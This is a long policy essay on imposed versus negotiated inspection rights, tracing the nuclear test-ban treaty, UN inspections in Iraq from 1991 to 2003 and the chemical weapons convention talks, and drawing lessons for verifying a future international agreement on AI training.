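# Imposed and negotiated inspection access: Iraq, chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards, and what an AI agreement could obtain

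## What an inspection right consists of, and who can impose one

In an on-site inspection, foreign or international officials visit a place on a state's territory to check whether the state is keeping an arms control commitment. Inspectors may count missiles, weigh nuclear material, take soil samples or go through a factory's records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that checks civilian nuclear programmes, has carried out such visits since its founding in 1957, and most large arms control agreements since the late 1980s provide for them. IAEA inspectors made 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities in 1997, according to *On-site Inspections and Verification* (1999), a journal issue from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

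Inspectors' legal right of entry is either imposed or negotiated. The UN Security Council can impose access by ordering it, which binds the inspected state whether or not it agrees. Access is negotiated when the state accepts it by joining a treaty or agreement. Members of an international agreement to limit or supervise the training of powerful AI systems would need some way to check on one another, and what they could check would depend heavily on which kind of access their inspectors had.

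Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, wrote in the UNIDIR issue that an inspection visit can confirm only that nothing illicit appears to be going on at one place at one time. Determining whether the whole country is complying takes other information.

### Seven questions

ElBaradei also pointed out that the legal text behind an inspection limits the inspectors as well as empowering them, because they can never be stricter than the text allows. So it helps to break an inspection right into its parts before comparing it with another. Seven questions cover most of what matters.

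1. Who may trigger the inspection?
2. Who may stop it?
3. How much notice does the host get?
4. Which places does it cover?
5. What may inspectors do inside?
6. What may the host shield?
7. What follows a refusal?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion, is a convenient example because its negotiators fought over nearly all seven answers and wrote them down in detail. It is an example only on paper. In September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reported that the treaty had still not taken effect, thirty years after Clinton signed it. Its inspectors have held field exercises, but no state has yet had to let them in.

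Any member could request an inspection of any other. The request must rest on readings from the treaty's worldwide network of seismic, sound and radioactivity sensors, information from national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote intelligence tools), or both, according to the treaty text reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). Some governments wanted to exclude national technical means, arguing that the few countries with good satellites would use them selectively. The United States insisted on allowing them and prevailed, according to the American article-by-article analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*.

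The test-ban treaty bars nationals of both the requesting and the inspected state from the inspection team, though the requester may propose an observer. Other agreements also tend to assign challenge inspections, in which one member asks for a visit because it suspects another of a violation, to international bodies. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) sorted 99 verification mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements by who does the inspecting. In two-party agreements, the parties nearly always inspect each other (58 of 61 mechanisms). International bodies conduct only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections. Thirteen is a small number, and the count is of mechanisms, not of visits that took place. Still, the pattern fits the intuition that a state will more readily open a suspect site to a neutral team than to its accuser.

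### Blocking votes and approving votes

A request for an inspection goes to an executive council, a committee of member states. The council's voting rule determines how easily the accused state's allies can stop the inspection.

Under a blocking vote, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this rule for challenge inspections. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the council 12 hours to halt an inspection by a vote of three quarters of all its members. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

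Under an approving vote, an inspection goes ahead only if enough members agree. The test-ban treaty requires at least 30 of its council's 51 members to vote yes within 96 hours. Otherwise, preparations stop and the request fails.

The two rules differ more than the numbers suggest, because abstentions help the accused under an approving vote and the accuser under a blocking vote. On a council of 51, the approving vote would let 22 members stop an inspection by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Under a three-quarters blocking vote, 39 members would have to vote against the inspection to stop it, so it would go ahead if 13 abstained or stayed away. Many governments might do so, since they would rather not take sides in a quarrel between large powers.

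The distribution of seats makes the test-ban threshold even harder to reach. The treaty divides the council among six regions, of which the largest are Africa (ten seats), North America and Western Europe (ten), and Latin America and the Caribbean (nine). A requesting state that won all their votes would have 29, one short of the threshold.

The 30-vote requirement was a compromise. The "red light" camp wanted every request to succeed automatically unless the council voted it down in time. The "green light" camp wanted a vote in favour before any inspection began, and some of its members held out for two thirds, or 34 votes. According to the American analysis, the compromise made it possible to conclude the treaty. It is doubtful that the compromise left a usable right to inspect. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites the US National Academy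 of Sciences, which conceded that the council might expect so much evidence that it never orders an inspection. The paper adds that a state's best evidence may come from intelligence that it cannot show to the other fifty members, or that they would not trust if it did.

A treaty can also mix the two rules. A test-ban inspection is hard to start, because the council must vote for it, but fairly hard to cut short once it has begun. The team reports within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the whole council, 26 members, votes within 72 hours to end it. The team needs 26 votes in favour before taking the most intrusive steps, which are drilling for radioactive samples and staying past the first 60 days.

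If the council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations, suspend its right to make further requests, and suspend its right to sit on the council.

### From the request to the site

The host of a test-ban inspection could have more than five days' warning, although the minimum notice of the team's arrival at its point of entry, usually an airport, is 24 hours. The head of the treaty organisation must pass the request to the accused state within six hours and seek an explanation, which the state has 72 hours to supply. The council then has until the end of the fourth day to vote, and the team until the end of the sixth to arrive. This warning matters more when evidence is short-lived. A computer log can disappear in seconds. Some traces of an underground explosion also fade fast, which is why several delegations resisted compulsory consultations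 before a request.

The treaty covers any place under a member's jurisdiction or control, but one inspection covers a single continuous area of at most 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across. If a member controls a site in a country that never joined, that country can refuse entry, and the member then only has to show that it did everything necessary to obtain it. According to the American commentary on the inspection rules, in the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*, negotiators meant the clause to cover military bases and other government property, not facilities that private companies own. An AI agreement with the same wording would therefore not cover a company's computing site in a country outside the agreement.

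Inside the area, up to 40 inspectors may work for 60 days, or 130 days with the extension. They must start with the least intrusive methods and move to more intrusive ones only as needed. The host may strike individual inspectors off the list, but only before it receives notice of an inspection.

Under managed access, the inspected state may protect national security and confidential information unrelated to the inspection, and it may take account of its constitution's limits on searches and seizures. In exchange, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying, and it may not use these protections to conceal a violation. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the inspected state makes the final decision on any access. Inspectors who are refused entry cannot force their way in, but they can argue, accept a substitute and record what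 happened in their report, which must describe how much access they got.

### Refusal, treaties and the Security Council

If the host refuses outright, the test-ban council can ask it to correct the situation by a deadline. If the host does not, the conference of all members can suspend its rights under the treaty and recommend collective measures against it. Either body can also take the case to the United Nations. As Chalmers and Wingo note, any decision to remedy a violation needs the votes of two thirds of the members of the body making it, a higher threshold than for starting the inspection.

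Members of the test-ban treaty can also withdraw on six months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests, and each state judges for itself whether that has happened. Other states can decline to join. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026 (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*), but the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states on a fixed list have ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China are among the nuclear powers that refuse (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The basic weakness of negotiated access is that it reaches only the states that want it, or at least want what comes with it, and lasts only as long as they do.

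The Security Council can act without that consent. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then decide on measures short of force, such as cutting off trade and communications, and if it considers those inadequate, it can turn to blockade or military action. Every UN member has agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter generally bars the UN from intervening in a state's domestic affairs, but it exempts enforcement under Chapter VII. States consented to this system in general when they signed the Charter, but a state subject to a particular order has no further say. The Council used this authority in 1991, when Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to admit weapons inspectors.

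The Council's voting rule determines which states can be forced to accept inspections, as Iraq was. A binding decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending peaceful settlements under Chapter VI or dealing with regional arrangements. This duty does not apply under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto an inspection order against itself.

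The Security Council cannot impose access on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. The leading AI powers can therefore obtain access to each other only by negotiation. Each can also use its veto to protect any other country. The treaties allow an appeal to the United Nations as a last resort, but a binding order sought that way can be vetoed too. The Council could in principle order inspections of AI facilities in a third country if none of the five permanent members vetoed the resolution.

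### What there would be to inspect

Companies build the most capable AI models in data centers, large buildings that house specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. A training run is the long computation, usually on thousands of chips, that produces a model. A run's size is the amount of compute it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The trained model consists of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so companies guard them closely.

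An agreement might contain several kinds of rule, and each would depend on different parts of an inspection right. To check a limit on compute, inspectors would have to establish how much calculation the chips had done, perhaps without seeing the model. If the agreement required large runs to be declared, the main concern would be an undeclared run, possibly in an unlisted building, so it would matter a great deal which places the right covers and who can trigger a visit. If it required safety tests, someone would have to examine the model itself or trust a report from those who had, so the parties would argue about what the host may keep from inspectors.

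| Question | Iraq, 1991–2003 | Chemical weapons challenge inspection | IAEA complementary access | Iran's nuclear agreement | American–Soviet inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it? | | | | | |
| Who may stop it? | | | | | |
| How much notice does the host get? | | | | | |
| Which places does it cover? | | | | | |
| What may inspectors do inside? | | | | | |
| What may the host shield? | | | | | |
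| What follows a refusal? | | | | | |

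## Iraq, 1991–2003: access demanded by the Security Council

The fullest trial of imposed access took place in Iraq, in two rounds. From 1991 to 1998, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), created by the Security Council, searched for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, while the IAEA inspected the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, carried out inspections alongside the IAEA for less than four months before the American-led invasion of March 2003.

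### What the Council ordered

In *Resolution 687* (1991), the ceasefire resolution adopted on 3 April after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered "immediate on-site inspection", based on Iraq's own declarations and on any further locations UNSCOM named. Inspectors could therefore go to undeclared sites from the start, but the Council did not spell out what they could do there. The best-known phrase from these years, "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", dates from four months later, though writers often attribute it to Resolution 687.

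UN officials filled the gap with a list of detailed rights, which they sent to Baghdad on 6 May as a proposed exchange of letters. Iraq rejected the list as an infringement of its sovereignty. But it signed on 14 May under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of renewed military action, as the former UNSCOM inspector Tucker recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996). So even this imposed regime rested in part on a document that Iraq had signed.

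In June 1991 IAEA inspectors glimpsed lorries carrying calutrons, giant electromagnets that can enrich uranium for bombs. Iraqi guards kept the inspectors out of the barracks where the lorries had gone until the cargo had left. American satellites tracked it to a base at Fallujah, and when the inspectors caught up with the convoy there, soldiers fired over their heads. On 15 August, after this confrontation, the Security Council unanimously adopted the more strongly worded *Resolution 707* (1991). It demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to any area, facility, equipment, record or vehicle inspectors wished to see, an end to all concealment, and free use of aircraft. In October, Resolution 715 approved a plan for long-term monitoring to stop Iraq from rebuilding what it had lost.

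On paper, these texts set the strictest possible terms on the seven questions about an inspection right. UNSCOM and the IAEA could trigger an inspection themselves, and no committee of states could vote to stop one. Inspectors did not have to give Iraq notice. They could go anywhere, copy records, take samples and photographs, interview staff and install cameras. Iraq had no right to refuse entry or exempt anything from inspection, and a refusal went straight to the Security Council.

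Iraq accepted inspections because it had just lost a war and was still under economic and military pressure. The Council made the formal ceasefire conditional on Iraq accepting Resolution 687. The embargo on Iraqi exports, above all oil, would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had met every disarmament demand. The states that had driven Iraq out of Kuwait could also attack again.

### Standoffs, 1991 to 1996

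In September 1991 an IAEA team entered a nuclear design centre in Baghdad and found documents and microfilm on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in the car park and told them they could go if they left the papers behind. Iraq gave way after four days. The dispute was over whether the inspectors could remove evidence, since they had already used their right of entry.

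The following July, UNSCOM asked to search the Agriculture Ministry after a tip that Iraq kept missile documents there. According to Tucker, Iraq refused for 17 days and opened the building only when the Council threatened military action.

UNSCOM had the right to arrive without notice, but its inspectors needed helicopters to reach distant sites, and Iraq insisted on 15 hours' warning so that it could stand down its air defences. UNSCOM would declare a large block of airspace to disguise the target, but anyone hiding something inside that block still had most of a day to move it.

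There were then no more large standoffs until 1996, when UNSCOM began to inspect the organisations it suspected of hiding weapons and documents. In March a team visited 14 sites and had to wait outside five of them. The delays lasted more than 17 hours at the first, 12 at the second, about three at each of the next two and four at the last, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996). Inside the first building, a ministry in Baghdad, the team found a burning incinerator. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, admitted that any incriminating documents were probably gone. Iraq's ambassador to the UN replied that every building has some kind of smoke coming out of it.

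The delays hurt Iraq as well as the inspectors. After a delay, UNSCOM could not tell whether banned items had been on the site when its team arrived, so a search that found nothing did little to clear Iraq of suspicion.

In June Iraq went from delaying inspectors to turning them away. UNSCOM picked six sites, most connected with the Republican Guard and Special Republican Guard, and Iraq barred inspectors from four. On 12 June the Council unanimously demanded access in Resolution 1060, but Iraq refused entry again the next day.

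### The 1996 terms for "sensitive sites"

UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, flew to Baghdad and signed a joint statement with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, on 22 June. Iraq again promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to every site, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns. Ekeus also issued special procedures that allowed a delay before inspectors entered sites Iraq declared sensitive. Entry teams at these sites were limited to four inspectors, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman*. While the team waited, inspectors were to watch the gates and helicopters were to watch from above. These procedures introduced managed access, which the inspection regime's founding texts did not provide for.

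At a briefing that the United Nations (1996) recorded days later, Ekeus explained that the organizations he suspected of hiding weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein and his family. Searching those organizations' buildings for missile parts could reveal how to find him. Iraq therefore had both a good reason and a bad one for keeping inspectors out, and the inspectors at the gate could not tell which applied. An AI agreement would run into the same problem if a state trained models on computers that its intelligence services also used.

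Ekeus defended the terms for years. He told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that they "implied some delay of access" without giving up control of the site, and that every Council member except the United States and Britain welcomed them, according to the inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*. A declassified US Department of Defense note, *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, records his view that he had no other way to make Iraq comply. According to the note, Baghdad then used the terms to delay and limit access to security facilities and ministries.

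Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekeus in 1997, wrote more harshly in 1999 that Ekeus had let Iraq severely restrict access to any site it called sensitive, and that "The cave-in had begun." When the passage came up again in a 2000 exchange of letters with Byman in *Foreign Affairs*, Ekeus answered that Iraq had promised in writing to do the direct opposite. Butler had been milder while in office. At a February 1998 briefing recorded by the United Nations (1998), he denied that Ekeus had written a bad document and blamed the way Iraq applied it.

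Ekeus was right that the text renewed Iraq's whole promise and closed no site by name, but his critics had the stronger argument about what happened in practice. On 16 and 18 July, less than four weeks after the signing, Iraq stopped a team on the road to a site, saying that the route passed through "presidential areas". Inspectors saw the site on 21 July, by invitation and outside their normal procedures. According to the United Nations' October *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), it belonged to the Special Republican Guard, and the Iraqis said the suspicious traffic around it was deliveries of concrete pillars that resembled Scud missiles. The critics still need to explain what Ekeus should have done instead. A unanimous resolution had just failed to secure access, and the remaining option was a credible threat of force, which he had no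 authority to make.

### Presidential sites and the end of UNSCOM

Iraq also accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. On 13 November 1997 it expelled the American inspectors, and Butler pulled out the rest. A Russian-led initiative got them back a week later, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UNSCOM* (1997). When Butler went to Baghdad in December, Aziz told him that Iraq recognised five classes of site.

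| Class of site | What Iraq would allow in December 1997 |
|---|---|
| Normal sites, such as factories, military camps and warehouses | Inspection without restriction |
| National security sites, such as those of the Republican Guard and the intelligence agencies | Inspection under the 1996 terms, except for the most secret rooms |
| Presidential and "sovereign" sites, including ministry headquarters | No inspection and no overflight |
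| Civilian sites and private homes | Inspection only with the owner's permission, which Iraq was reluctant to seek |
| Foreign sites, such as embassies and foreign companies | Whatever UNSCOM could arrange with the owners |

Butler asked for a map of the presidential sites, so that the Council could at least see how much of the country Iraq was excluding. Aziz refused, saying that the United States would use it to choose bombing targets. He justified the exclusion by citing courteous language in a recent statement by the Council's own president, which mentioned respect for Iraq's national security, sovereignty and dignity. Aziz did make concessions on national security sites. He accepted larger teams and agreed that the chief inspector could enter immediately to halt all movement and stop anyone from burning papers.

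The Council rejected the exclusion, and the United States built up its forces in the Gulf. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz that opened eight presidential sites to inspection. The sites held more than 1,000 buildings, according to Inter Press Service. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors there, in a special group under a commissioner appointed by Annan. The existing procedures would still apply in the rest of the country.

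Butler welcomed the deal because it let him decide when inspectors would visit and opened places that Aziz had called absolutely off limits. When a reporter asked how an inspection involving so many people could surprise anyone, Butler did not answer directly.

The arrangement collapsed before the end of 1998. In November, after a further breakdown, Iraq again promised full cooperation, but Butler reported in mid-December that it had not kept its word. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), inspectors who entered the former headquarters of the Special Security Organization found that Iraq had emptied it and would not say where the contents were. Iraq was also still withholding an air force document on its use of chemical munitions in the 1980s, which inspectors had found in July but had not been able to keep. UNSCOM left, American and British aircraft and missiles struck Iraq for four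 days, and no UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years.

Ekeus thought that Iraq had lost its reasons for cooperating long before the bombing. In an account published by UNA-UK, the British United Nations Association, he said that Iraq saw little point in helping inspectors once it had no prospect of sanctions relief. He blamed a statement by Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, which Aziz took to mean that the United States wanted Saddam Hussein gone whatever Iraq did about its weapons. Lifting the embargo required the Council's agreement, so the United States could block it alone with its veto.

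### The second round, under Resolution 1441

The Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in Resolution 1284 of December 1999. National governments had lent and paid for almost all of UNSCOM's staff, which added to the suspicion that they worked for American intelligence. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees. Iraq kept them out until November 2002, when the United States was already preparing for war.

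Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously that month, gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and warned of serious consequences. The Council also took back the concessions of the 1990s, giving inspectors the same access to presidential sites as to any other site and the right to interview Iraqis without a government official present, in Iraq or abroad.

Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The IAEA made another 237 at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). UNMOVIC's chairman was Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA during the first round of inspections. At the end of February, he reported in the United Nations' *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) that every UNMOVIC inspection had been unannounced and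 that Iraq had given prompt access "in virtually all cases", including to presidential sites and private houses. Inspectors saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. UNMOVIC then had 84 inspectors in Iraq.

Blix distinguished Iraq's cooperation on process, which was mostly good, from its cooperation on substance, which was poor. Iraq had handed over a declaration of more than 12,000 pages, but the weapons sections contained little new information. UNMOVIC asked to interview 54 Iraqi scientists privately, and 14 had agreed by the time the inspectors left. Blix warned that Iraq's form of government cast doubt even on what those witnesses said. The right to interview people privately is of little use if they expect the secret police to question them afterwards.

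### Why access could not prove absence

The questions that stayed open came from bookkeeping. For each type of weapon, UNSCOM drew up what it called a material balance:

unaccounted for = acquired − used − verifiably destroyed

Inspectors used import records, production records and information from suppliers to estimate what Iraq had acquired, but they struggled to verify what it had destroyed. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal, although Resolution 687 required it to hand everything over. In March 1992 it admitted that it had hidden 85 operational missiles and more than 130 warheads from inspectors, and claimed to have since destroyed them. Iraq later said it had expected disclosure to prolong its dealings with UNSCOM. The secrecy prolonged them instead, because Iraq said it had kept no full record of the destruction and inspectors could not account for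 everything it had acquired.

Searching more buildings would not have solved this, because an inspection that finds nothing clears only the place inspected, and Iraq had many thousands of other buildings. Physical traces of the destruction could help. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents, and in early 2003 its workers began digging up the remains while UNMOVIC watched. Together with an earlier UNSCOM excavation, the digging accounted for 128 bombs and left 29 unaccounted for. AI inspectors would be in a similar position if a government wiped the logs of an undeclared training run, even if it had since deleted the model and truthfully said so.

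By June 2003, UNMOVIC had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes, apart from one missile type that exceeded the permitted range. Blix told the Security Council that month that banned weapons might still exist, but that nobody should conclude that something exists "just because it is unaccounted for" (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003).

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, largely settled whether Iraq still had banned weapons. Unlike earlier inspectors, it could draw on an occupying army, captured officials and the government's own files. Its final report, which Duelfer oversaw in 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear weapons programme the same year. Searchers found some old chemical munitions but no militarily significant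 stockpile. The group also judged that Saddam Hussein had wanted to restore his weapons capability once sanctions ended. Iraq's central claim in 2003, that it no longer had the weapons, had therefore been broadly true, but giving inspectors prompt access to hundreds of sites had not convinced the United States and Britain.

### What came from access, and what came from elsewhere

Iraq had lost most of its arsenal by the end of the 1990s, but surprise inspections seem to account for little of that loss. According to Blix, Iraq had declared almost all the weapons that inspectors saw destroyed before 1998. The destruction of chemical weapons was over by the end of 1993, and that of missiles ended earlier.

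According to UNSCOM, the chemical disposal work ended a little later, in May 1994. That work disposed of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agent and 28,000 munitions. The order to declare and surrender weapons, backed by sanctions, achieved more here than the right to search for hidden ones.

Surprise visits to undeclared sites worked at first, especially against the nuclear and missile programmes. The calutrons are the clearest case, although inspectors knew what to look for from a human source and satellite pictures. Iraq had built that enrichment programme while under ordinary IAEA safeguards, a failure that later led the agency to seek wider rights. After 1992 the surprise visits repeatedly found nothing. Tucker blames Iraqi counterintelligence, which bugged hotel rooms, tapped telephones and planted agents. Hussein Kamel, the head of Iraq's weapons industries and Saddam Hussein's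 son-in-law, defected to Jordan in August 1995. When he met Ekeus, he recognised the UN interpreter as one of his own spies.

UNSCOM exposed the biological weapons programme mainly through trade records. Suppliers' figures showed that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, in 1988 alone. UNSCOM could trace 22 tons. Iraq said the other 17 had gone to health clinics, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing stock would have lasted them more than 80 years. Access to Al Hakam, a plant that supposedly made pesticide, then added to the evidence. Inspectors saw a dryer there that produced particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to lodge in human lungs.

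Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme on 1 July 1995, but it did not admit to putting the agents into weapons until after Kamel defected that August. Later that month it led UNSCOM to a chicken farm where crates held a huge store of weapons documents and components. Iraq had hidden them for almost four years, even though inspectors had the legal right to search every farm in the country.

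Monitoring was perhaps the most effective part of the regime. By 1997 some 150 cameras watched equipment that could serve either civilian or military purposes, and about 20 specialists made daily visits without notice, Ekeus said in Arms Control Today's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*. Other states had to report relevant exports to Iraq. UNMOVIC concluded in its 2007 retrospective, *Observations and Lessons Learned*, that monitoring had halted the missile projects Iraq was concealing in 1992 and 1993, and that Iraq resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when inspectors were absent. UNMOVIC was judging its own record and UNSCOM's, and sanctions also restrained Iraq in those years. But Kamel and other senior Iraqis said that inspections had deterred them.

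### How much depended on force

Iraq made its biggest concessions when an attack looked likely: the letters of May 1991, the ministry search of July 1992, the presidential sites in February 1998 and the return of inspectors in November 2002. In March and June 1996, when the Council backed its demands mostly with words, Iraq kept inspectors waiting or sent them away. The threat of force and the unity of the Council often went together, so their effects are hard to separate with so few episodes.

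The threat of force mattered most at guarded sites, where Iraq had more to lose by letting inspectors in. It explains much less about Iraq's cooperation with routine inspection work. UNSCOM recorded steady Iraqi cooperation in destroying the chemical stockpile, and it reported in April 1996 that Iraq had met its obligations in most of that period's inspections. Monitoring teams kept visiting factories even in September 1996, when a clash between Iraq and the United States grounded their aircraft. Iraq had a reason to tolerate this work as long as it hoped to sell its oil again.

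Using force did not restore access either. The bombing of December 1998 came after the inspectors had left, and Iraq then refused to let them return. Threatening force can get inspectors into a building, but carrying out the threat leaves the host government with one less reason to comply.

In 2002 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, proposed "coercive inspections" to make the threat of force more immediate. A multinational military force would have accompanied the inspectors, with the power to keep aircraft and vehicles away from a site and to fight its way in if necessary. Iraq would have had to accept this or be invaded. The Security Council did not adopt the plan. It might have prevented the delays of 1996, but by early 2003 Iraq was admitting inspectors promptly without it, and a military escort could not have supplied the missing records of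 1991.

UNMOVIC doubted that anyone would copy its powers to go anywhere at any time, because they resulted from a war the Council had supported. It considered unity among the permanent members a prerequisite for effective inspections, but that unity had weakened within a few years. France and Russia pressed for an end to sanctions while the United States and Britain resisted, and Iraq learned to exploit their disagreement.

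## The chemical weapons challenge inspection: from "anytime, anywhere" to managed access

The Security Council wrote Iraq's inspection terms without expecting its own members to be bound by them. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what governments accept when the same rules will apply to them. The convention bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Diplomats finished it in September 1992 after 23 years of talks, according to Spring (1992) in *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*. They negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum of about 40 states that decides by consensus. Challenge inspections were among the last issues they settled.

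### The American offer of 1984

On 18 April 1984, Vice-President George Bush presented an American draft treaty in Geneva. Under its "open invitation" scheme, every member would open its military and other government-owned or -controlled sites to international inspectors at short notice, according to *Conference on Disarmament ends work for 1984*. Rolf Ekeus, who later ran UNSCOM, chaired the negotiating committee that year.

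The American position became known as "anytime, anywhere", but the draft offered less access than that. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) describes two tiers of sites. Government sites would have to admit inspectors on 48 hours' notice, but all other sites, including private factories, could refuse. The drafters had in mind the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and they considered searches of government property reasonable.

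A panel of five states would decide on each request to inspect a government site, so no state could start such an inspection alone. The panel would consist of the United States, the Soviet Union, one more country from each of their blocs, and one non-aligned country, which might often have had the deciding vote.

The two tiers favoured the United States, whose chemical companies were private. In a country where the state owned the factories, nearly all of them would fall into the tier where the government could not refuse an inspection. The United States reduced this advantage in April 1986 by adding to that tier private sites that supplied goods or services to a government. The Soviet Union wanted the treaty to cover every private site, including plants that American companies owned abroad.

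The Soviet Union had dismissed the draft as soon as it appeared, according to a Federation of American Scientists chronology. The Soviets held that a government could refuse any request for an inspection.

### Soviet acceptance and American doubts

In February 1987 the Soviet Union accepted mandatory inspections of declared sites and of places where chemical weapons had reportedly been used. In August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted them everywhere, at short notice and without a right of refusal. Britain had made this easier to accept in 1986 by suggesting that a host could offer alternatives to full entry, such as letting inspectors watch a building from outside or take samples around it. The Soviet Union and the United States also agreed in a separate 1987 treaty to inspect each other's missile sites.

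That October a Soviet negotiator, Nikita Smidovich, spelled out the new terms, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987) reprinted. Inspectors would reach any site within 48 hours of a request. The host could propose alternatives, but the accusing state would decide whether they were good enough.

The United States now had to decide whether it wanted the strict inspections it had asked for. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that some American officials had championed them while fully confident that the Soviets would refuse, and that the demands were now causing intense debate in the military and the intelligence agencies. The federation was campaigning for the treaty and named no officials, so this is weak evidence of a bluff. The timing fits, though, since American policy began to shift only after the Soviet Union had agreed.

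Other governments also had to take a position, which, as Bernauer noted, most of them had not needed to do while the two blocs disagreed. Argentina, Brazil, India, Yugoslavia and China were particularly worried that an accuser might use an inspection to embarrass a rival or spy on it.

By 1989 the negotiators were stuck on what would happen if a host offered an alternative to entry and the accuser rejected it. Western and socialist governments mostly wanted the inspection to go ahead in full unless the accuser was satisfied. China and India gave some support to letting the inspectors decide. Several non-aligned states wanted to refer the dispute to the Executive Council, which could have delayed the inspection or settled the matter on political grounds.

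A year later, in *The Chemical Weapons Negotiations at a Critical Juncture* (1990), Johan Molander, the deputy head of Sweden's delegation, reported that the camps were further apart than anyone had realised. He wrote that non-aligned countries were more willing than expected to accept mandatory inspections, provided that the new international organisation ran them rather than observers from the accusing state. China wanted to limit inspections to sites "relevant" to the convention and to have the organisation approve each one first. Molander objected that the council would have no independent information to judge relevance, and that votes would go against unpopular states. No other country supported China's proposal in substance.

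Britain, by contrast, had held trial inspections at some of its most secret sites, and a minister told the conference that inspectors could have access to any site in the United Kingdom. The United States said only that it was reviewing its policy. According to Molander, many delegates felt that the United States had proposed challenge inspections and was now "not taking yes for an answer".

### Why the United States retreated in 1991

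On 15 July 1991 the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia proposed a narrower scheme. As Colonel James Covington, the senior chemical officer on the US Joint Staff, explained it to American soldiers, talks over the site's boundary and the inspectors' activities inside could last up to six and a half days. The host would have the final say on what inspectors saw and could close some buildings to them, but would then have to offer another way to settle their concern. Possible alternatives included flights over the site and observation platforms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Stance on Inspections Roils Chemical-Arms Talks*.

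Covington urged caution because of national security, company secrets and legal limits. He also wrote that "anywhere, any time" went well beyond what the United States had meant in 1984. He had some basis for this, since inspections of most private sites could be refused under the 1984 draft. But the draft gave no right to refuse inspections of government sites, and the 1991 scheme let the host close parts of those sites to inspectors too.

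The Constitution does not explain that change well, because the American drafters had already taken it into account in 1984. Concern about company secrets does not explain the change much better. In October 1987 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90% of American chemical manufacturing, had endorsed the treaty, although it asked for protection of confidential information.

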